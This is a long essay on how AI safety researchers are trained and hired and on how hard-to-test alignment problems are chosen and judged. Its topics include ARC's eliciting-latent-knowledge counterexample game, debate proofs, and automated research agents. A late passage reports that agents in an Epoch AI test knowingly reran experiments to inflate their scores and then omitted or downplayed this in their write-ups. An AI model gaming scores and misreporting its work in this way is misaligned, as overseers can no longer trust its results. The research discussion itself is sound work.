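| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | More than 35% joined Anthropic |
| PIBBSS | About 3 months | About 20 fellows at a time; more than 73 alumni since 2022 | Government, AI safety laboratories, universities and independent research |

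The MATS and Anthropic figures come from advertisements for new applicants, so the programmes had a reason to choose flattering ones.

Anthropic's fellows work on empirical questions and aim for a public output such as a paper, and more than 65% have published. At MATS, a large group of mentors from Anthropic and other organisations pitches projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some before choosing. Alon makes new students in his laboratory wait three months before they commit to a problem, by which time a MATS fellowship would be ending.

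MATS also has a theory track, whose eight groups of projects include agent foundations, the theory of neural networks and AI welfare. MATS acknowledges that theoretical results usually take longer, and expects many of these fellows to continue after the programme ends. Two other organisations focus on people from outside machine learning. PIBBSS (2026), whose parent organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits mainly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. Iliad, which promotes applied mathematics for alignment, selects people by their estimated mathematical ability. It runs taught courses of three or four weeks and a fellowship of about three months, according to its *Announcing* (2026).

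### What employers want

A fellow's choice of project also depends on who is hiring. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS reported on 31 interviews with senior people in the field and described three types of worker. Iterators run many experiments and learn quickly from the results. Connectors link theory to experiment and come up with new research directions. Amplifiers manage people and projects.

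Most organisations wanted iterators, and few wanted connectors who didn't already have a strong record. Several interviewees asked for about 50 iterators, ten amplifiers and one or two connectors. MATS therefore decided to favour iterators, who are also easier to identify and can be useful early on. It thought connectors needed something closer to a residency than a bootcamp, because they develop through long conversations with other researchers and may produce little in the meantime.

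The interviews are good evidence about the jobs available in 2024, but not about what the field needed. As one commenter pointed out, asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small organisations had been built around one founder's idea and needed people to carry it out.

MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews in late 2025. Employers still preferred iterators, but most technical organisations interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experimental work. MATS thought that training people who can set research agendas might do more good than training more people to follow existing ones. But fellows currently applying for jobs still face employers who prefer iterators.

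### Recruitment through a community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety from outside the field in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe a community that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and out of concern about human extinction. In their example of a typical path, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI and the future, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The community recruits through forums, career advice and prize competitions, and Ahmed and colleagues argue that its recruitment and research reinforce each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says they also noted how heavily the community relies on trust and reputation.

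A funder's survey supports this account of recruitment. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that in 2023, 25% of respondents named university groups among the four main influences on their careers, and 20% named 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The funder paid for the programmes whose influence it was measuring, so its survey may have reached mostly people who knew them. Most people who publish safety papers at the big conferences also have no visible link to this community, so its habits can explain only part of the field.

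In the 2025 interviews, employers said that having worked with a candidate, or hearing praise from a trusted colleague, was better evidence than publications. This weakens the worked example, because a fellow with a good mentor may get a job without a paper. Relying on personal knowledge and recommendations makes sense for hard-to-test problems, where a paper is weaker evidence of its author's ability. But a newcomer then needs a respected mentor in the same area, and some areas have very few.

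### Few supervisors, few successors

Even with enough money, a senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of people well. MATS has done a lot to ease the general shortage of mentors, going from 20 mentors for 63 fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme to 100 mentors for 120 fellows in summer 2026. But an expert on red-teaming cannot easily supervise a project in agent foundations. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, whereas the 2025 tally lists only eight people at organisations that mainly do agent foundations.

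A shortage of supervisors can make itself worse. Suppose a field starts with equal numbers of supervisors for the quick and slow projects, and each takes the same number of fellows for 12 weeks. If the fellows who get a paper become the next supervisors, 71% of supervisors will work on quick projects after one generation, 86% after two and 94% after three. This adds numbers to Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob, and the shift happens even if nobody prefers the quick project. The real shift would be smaller because some fellows without papers stay in the field, but the process would still favour areas with fast feedback.

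Newcomers may also choose an area because it has people who can supervise them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes two language researchers on the popularity of interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

Organisers have found partial substitutes for mentors. In 2023, PIBBSS let a few fellows work without a mentor and thought this went well, though it had set a high bar for these fellows (PIBBSS's *Retrospective*). Peers can help too. In a MATS survey of alumni, 82% considered their peers a major part of the programme's value, and 72% said the same of mentors. Courses such as Iliad's reach more people per teacher, as Delbrück's phage course did, but someone still has to supervise the research afterwards.

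### The case for starting with feedback

Inexperienced researchers have good reasons to avoid problems that give them no feedback. In the worked example, a sound quick project has only an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, so a fellow with ten failures in ten weeks should suspect the approach. A fellow on a slow project makes only two attempts in that time, and a sound slow project has a 64% chance of failing both. After two failures, that fellow still can't tell whether the idea was bad, the work was bad, or they were unlucky, and they have had far less practice at judging ideas.

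The 2024 interviews support the same conclusion. Inexperienced connectors tended not to contribute much, and many had built theories of AI risk that no available evidence could change. In *How To Choose A Subproblem*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center describes mentoring young theorists who had won mathematics medals but had never spent more than ten hours on one problem. They have ten weeks to work on a problem that might take ten days or ten years. They lose a little knowledge if they give up too early but may lose months or years if they give up too late, which beginners are especially prone to do because they don't want their first project to fail.

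The same researcher suggests cutting a 400-hour problem into pieces of about 20 hours, and those into pieces of one hour. A theorist can check a special case or draw a graph in an afternoon, so a beginner can get feedback while working on part of a hard-to-test problem. But judging whether the pieces together would still solve the original problem probably takes an experienced supervisor.

### Longer posts, or a later move

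Programmes could give people more time. The MATS extension lasts 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of applicants receive it, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. In the worked example, six more months raise the slow project's chance of a paper from 36% to 79%. MATS reports that 75% of the 36 fellows in a four-month extension in 2024 published results in some form. There was no comparison group, and MATS offers extensions to people who have already shown promise, so some of them might have published anyway.

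Longer posts also leave room for fewer people. A year's extension costs $92,160 in stipend alone, nearly as much as five of the 12-week stipends MATS offers for winter 2027. Some employers instead want four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would end before the fellow on the slow project had finished one attempt.

A job that does not depend on frequent papers would help slow work more than a few extra months would. PrincInt, the parent organisation of PIBBSS, has advertised two-year postdoctoral posts in mathematics for AI safety with the Fields Institute in Toronto. Two years allow about 20 attempts at the slow project, but if the postdoc has to apply for the next job after one year, only about ten of those attempts can help the application. Employers would also need to judge unfinished work by something other than results, such as whether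 the researcher found errors in earlier arguments or promptly dropped a bad approach.

Beginners could instead learn on testable problems and move to harder ones later, as Alon recommends. They would get early feedback and still take on ambitious work, but only if they do move, and there is little evidence on whether they do. The 75% of MATS alumni who stayed in AI safety or security may or may not have changed topics. yams and colleagues thought that experienced iterators often do well in connector roles, but gave no figure for how many take them up.

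Evidence from other sciences is discouraging. In Myers's study, even the scientists who won targeted grants later drifted away from the funder's topic. Working on neglected genes seems to hurt junior researchers' careers. If other unpopular subjects do the same, a researcher may want to wait for a secure job before moving to one, and by then changing subject is hard.

The PIBBSS fellowship shows that some people move into alignment after training in other fields. Its 2024 fellows were more senior than earlier ones and produced more complete work. But they had chosen to apply, and some of their strong results were in interpretability, where a newcomer can get results quickly. PIBBSS afterwards planned to restore a better balance of research directions, according to its *Retrospective* for that year.

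People who expect very capable AI soon may think there is no time for a two-stage career. Iliad (2026) gave short timelines as its reason for adding three more fellowship cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks before the end of the year. If that forecast is right, someone who spends five years on testable work first may get to the hard problems too late. Many people who start on the hard problems now but need five years to become good at them would also be too late.

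## Setting an agenda for problems that lack tests

People who take on a hard-to-test problem must still decide which part of it to work on, and their colleagues must tell good attempts from bad ones. Alignment researchers have mostly handled the first task by publishing lists of problems. For the second, they have tried several substitutes for experiments.

### What the problem lists include

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways a machine learning system could cause accidents, using an office-cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects), or switch off its vision so it sees no mess (reward hacking). Its owners cannot check every object before the robot throws it away (scalable oversight). It might experiment by putting a wet mop in a socket (safe exploration), or clean a factory floor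 the way it learned to clean an office (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and suggested experiments for each. They set superintelligence aside because they thought discussing extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative. Much of the safety work they described was doable in Fujimura's sense, partly because they had left out problems that nobody could test. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases to look for aspects that the original definitions miss.

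*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It excludes policy research, and none of its 13 headings is about the theory of agents and goals. Song and colleagues combined earlier lists, then revised the draft with comments from more than 100 people from 11 countries. They were looking for points of broad agreement, which is useful to governments that want to cooperate. But this procedure tends to drop ideas that only a few people believe in, and a hard-to-test problem may have many such ideas because no result settles which are wrong.

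The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse. Bengio and colleagues also call for evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. They consider the science for addressing AI-generated images of child abuse fairly mature and blame slow adoption of existing safeguards, so adding researchers may not be the most useful response to that problem.

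In its 2025 agenda, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team sketches an argument that a future system would be safe, looks for gaps in it, and tries to restate each gap as a problem for an existing field such as theoretical computer science. A complexity theorist can then work on the problem and have colleagues check the answer, but the agenda may miss gaps that no one in an existing field knows how to state. The team began with training systems to be honest, and it leaves misuse to other teams.

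There is little evidence that lists change what people work on. Researchers still use the terms "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight", so the 2016 list probably influenced the field's vocabulary. Yet in 2019 the three leading machine learning conferences accepted only nine safety papers, and the large increase came after ChatGPT. That count leaves out ordinary robustness research, where the list may have had more effect. A better test would count the new authors working on listed topics and on topics the drafters narrowly rejected, before and after publication. The Singapore lists are too recent for this, and Bengio and colleagues say only that they hope to inform funding.

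### Judging a proposal by trying to break it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical group, uses counterexamples instead of experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show under each possible plan, then chooses the plan whose video people would like best. That plan might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture. To predict the video correctly, the system must have worked out that the diamond will be gone. The problem is how to train it to report this.

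The obvious method is to train a part of the system, called the reporter, on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it answers harder ones honestly. But two different kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. One translates what the system has worked out into human terms, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and nobody can write training questions for those cases because nobody knows the right answers.

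Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a situation in which the method could produce a reporter that answers a simple question wrongly, even though the system has the information to answer it correctly. The situation must be possible but need not be likely. The builder can then argue that the situation is implausible or propose another method.

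For example, the builder might ask a trusted person to tamper with the vault and then label the data, since that person knows what happened even if observers do not. The breaker replies that the reporter could learn to imitate an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. Such a reporter would do perfectly in training and still miss tricks that only the AI system could devise.

ARC invited outsiders to propose methods in early 2022. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a method that survived all the known counterexamples, and a sufficiently promising new idea could win $50,000. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000.

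One winning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing a false picture of the diamond, a little faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two camera frames. An honest reporter's answer barely changes at that point, but a reporter that imitates human belief switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a system that represents the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the list but makes it describe a very different world, so an honest reporter's answers would also change sharply.

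No entry solved the problem. ARC published counterexamples to families of proposals that covered about 90% of the entries. It had already considered most of the approaches, which could mean that ARC had explored the possibilities well or that people who had read the same report thought alike.

The contest was also meant to bring people into the subject. One winner, Jacob Hilton, is now ARC's vice-president of research. Another, Sam Marks, later led Anthropic's blind audit of a model with a hidden aim. Both might have taken up such work without a prize.

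The game gives theorists feedback within hours, but a proposal that survives may still have a flaw that nobody has found. Suppose that 5% of proposals are sound. If breakers find the flaw in 90% of the others, a surviving proposal has a 34% chance of being sound. If they find it in only half, the chance is under 10%. Nobody knows the breakers' actual success rate. Theorists may also reject methods that would work in practice, because one far-fetched case is enough to defeat a proposal.

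ARC next worked on formalising the presumption of independence, the rule of thumb that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection. It now looks for explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour, which its executive director calls "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc*. Although ARC set out to work without experiments, it has found a benchmark useful for part of this work. It has developed ways to estimate certain averages by analysing a problem's structure, and it compares them with taking many random samples.

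### Proofs and milestones

A proof is a stronger check than a failed search for counterexamples, but it only establishes what follows from its assumptions. Proofs can help, for example, in research on debate between two AI models, where a dishonest debater can split a false argument into so many steps that its opponent cannot find the bad one. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

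In June 2025, UK AISI published a new form of debate in which one model breaks an argument into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. Its researchers proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that its conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Nobody can yet try the method on a superhuman system, but because of the proof, researchers can test part of the question now by checking whether the arguments people actually use are stable.

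A milestone can help where no proof is available, if researchers say in advance what would count as failure. Christiano and colleagues wrote in December 2021 that they were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022. By progress they meant getting closer to solving the problem or understanding clearly what makes it difficult. They deserve credit for naming a date, but a long list of counterexamples could count as the second kind of progress, so it is hard to say what result would have shown them to be wrong. They could instead have promised to drop the approach if none of the next 50 proposals survived a month of attacks by outsiders. These numbers are arbitrary, but setting them in advance would prevent anyone from reinterpreting the criterion afterwards.

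### Rules for claims that nobody can fully test

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes eight principles for the whole field. Among other things, researchers should register their hypotheses in advance, report failures, record what remains uncertain, and match the strength of a claim to the evidence. For any major safety claim, they should commission at least one replication from an independent team trying to prove them wrong. Reviewers would score a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle. A high score would mean that outsiders can check the claim, but it wouldn't show that the system is safe.

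A pilot study looked for five practices in ten alignment papers.

| Practice | Papers (of 10) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| States remaining risks or limitations | 9 | 60–98% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial tests | 4 | 17–69% |
| Shares enough material for others to check | 1 | 2–40% |
| Reports results completely | 1 | 2–40% |
| Has independent verification of its main claim | 0 | 0–28% |

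Of the four papers with worst-case tests, three were on red-teaming and one was on robustness, and such tests are the subject of both topics. None of the six papers on interpretability or training from human feedback included worst-case tests.

One person coded all ten papers, and a study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way. The last row may also understate how often claims are checked, because a paper counted only if it cited a replication, outside audit or outside red-team study of its own main claim, and other teams usually replicate a result only after it is published. Searching later papers for replications would be fairer. The pilot also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that alignment is worse than the rest of machine learning.

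The bigger obstacle is that a laboratory that adopted the rules on its own would have to pay for replications while its rivals published faster, so funders or conferences would probably have to make the rules mandatory. In their position paper, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński suggest a less expensive step, which is for authors to state which proxy they measured and which meaning of alignment it stands for. They also want separate groups of reviewers for different meanings, so that people who care about reliable chatbots do not judge work on preventing an AI takeover. But small groups of like-minded reviewers may be too easy on one another's work.

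### What AI research agents change

AI agents can now do some alignment research, and they do best where a benchmark can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents tried to train ten kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery and deception, out of small language models. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. For all ten kinds, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Training against only one benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over.

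Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the training hardware, while the researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues chose these kinds of misbehaviour because benchmarks for them already existed. They class eliciting latent knowledge and scalable oversight as hard to supervise.

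AI agents' reports can be unreliable even when there is a clear score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October. Two models each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the published method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and the transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. One write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and the other left them out. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. The researchers caught all this because they could inspect the runs and compare the scores. Without scores, they would have had much less to check the write-ups against.

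*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of research agents use narrow tasks with easily verified results. Such tests reveal little about how well agents do other kinds of research. The agents' limits may also change soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure as they grow.

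In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could mislead people about safety without intending to. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Alignment has many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is often wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one. Training an agent to win human approval on these tasks removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being studied.

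Combining many results does not solve this if they share a flaw. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about 0.03% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared mistaken assumption makes all five miss it, the figure rises to about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated when copies of one model do the research. Human researchers share assumptions too, but in most fields later experiments expose the mistakes. In alignment, researchers might discover the mistake only after a company has released a dangerous system.

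The toy model shows how agents could widen the gap between testable and hard-to-test problems. Suppose credit follows importance, and agents make each researcher five times as productive on the testable problem (*k* = 0.25) but no more productive on the hard-to-test one (*k* = 0.01).

| Situation | Researchers on testable / test-poor problem | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 25 / 75 | 2.82 |
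| With agents | 34 / 66 | 2.93 |
| With agents, and half the credit for the testable problem | 18 / 82 | 3.23 |
| Best possible split with agents | 11 / 89 | 3.29 |

Agents reduce the number of people the testable problem needs, but they also raise each person's chance of getting credit for working on it, so more people choose it. The field produces slightly more than before but falls much further short of what it could produce. If colleagues gave less credit for work that agents had made easy, researchers would move to the problem that lacks tests. Employers may already be starting to shift credit in this way, since most of those MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected connectors to become more valuable.

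Agents might also help with hard-to-test problems directly. Once someone has stated an alignment question as precisely as the one about debate, finding a proof is a crisp task. People would still have to choose the assumptions and decide which questions are worth the effort. Bowkis and colleagues classify steering a body of research as another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, so people would struggle to tell whether an agenda written by an agent was good.
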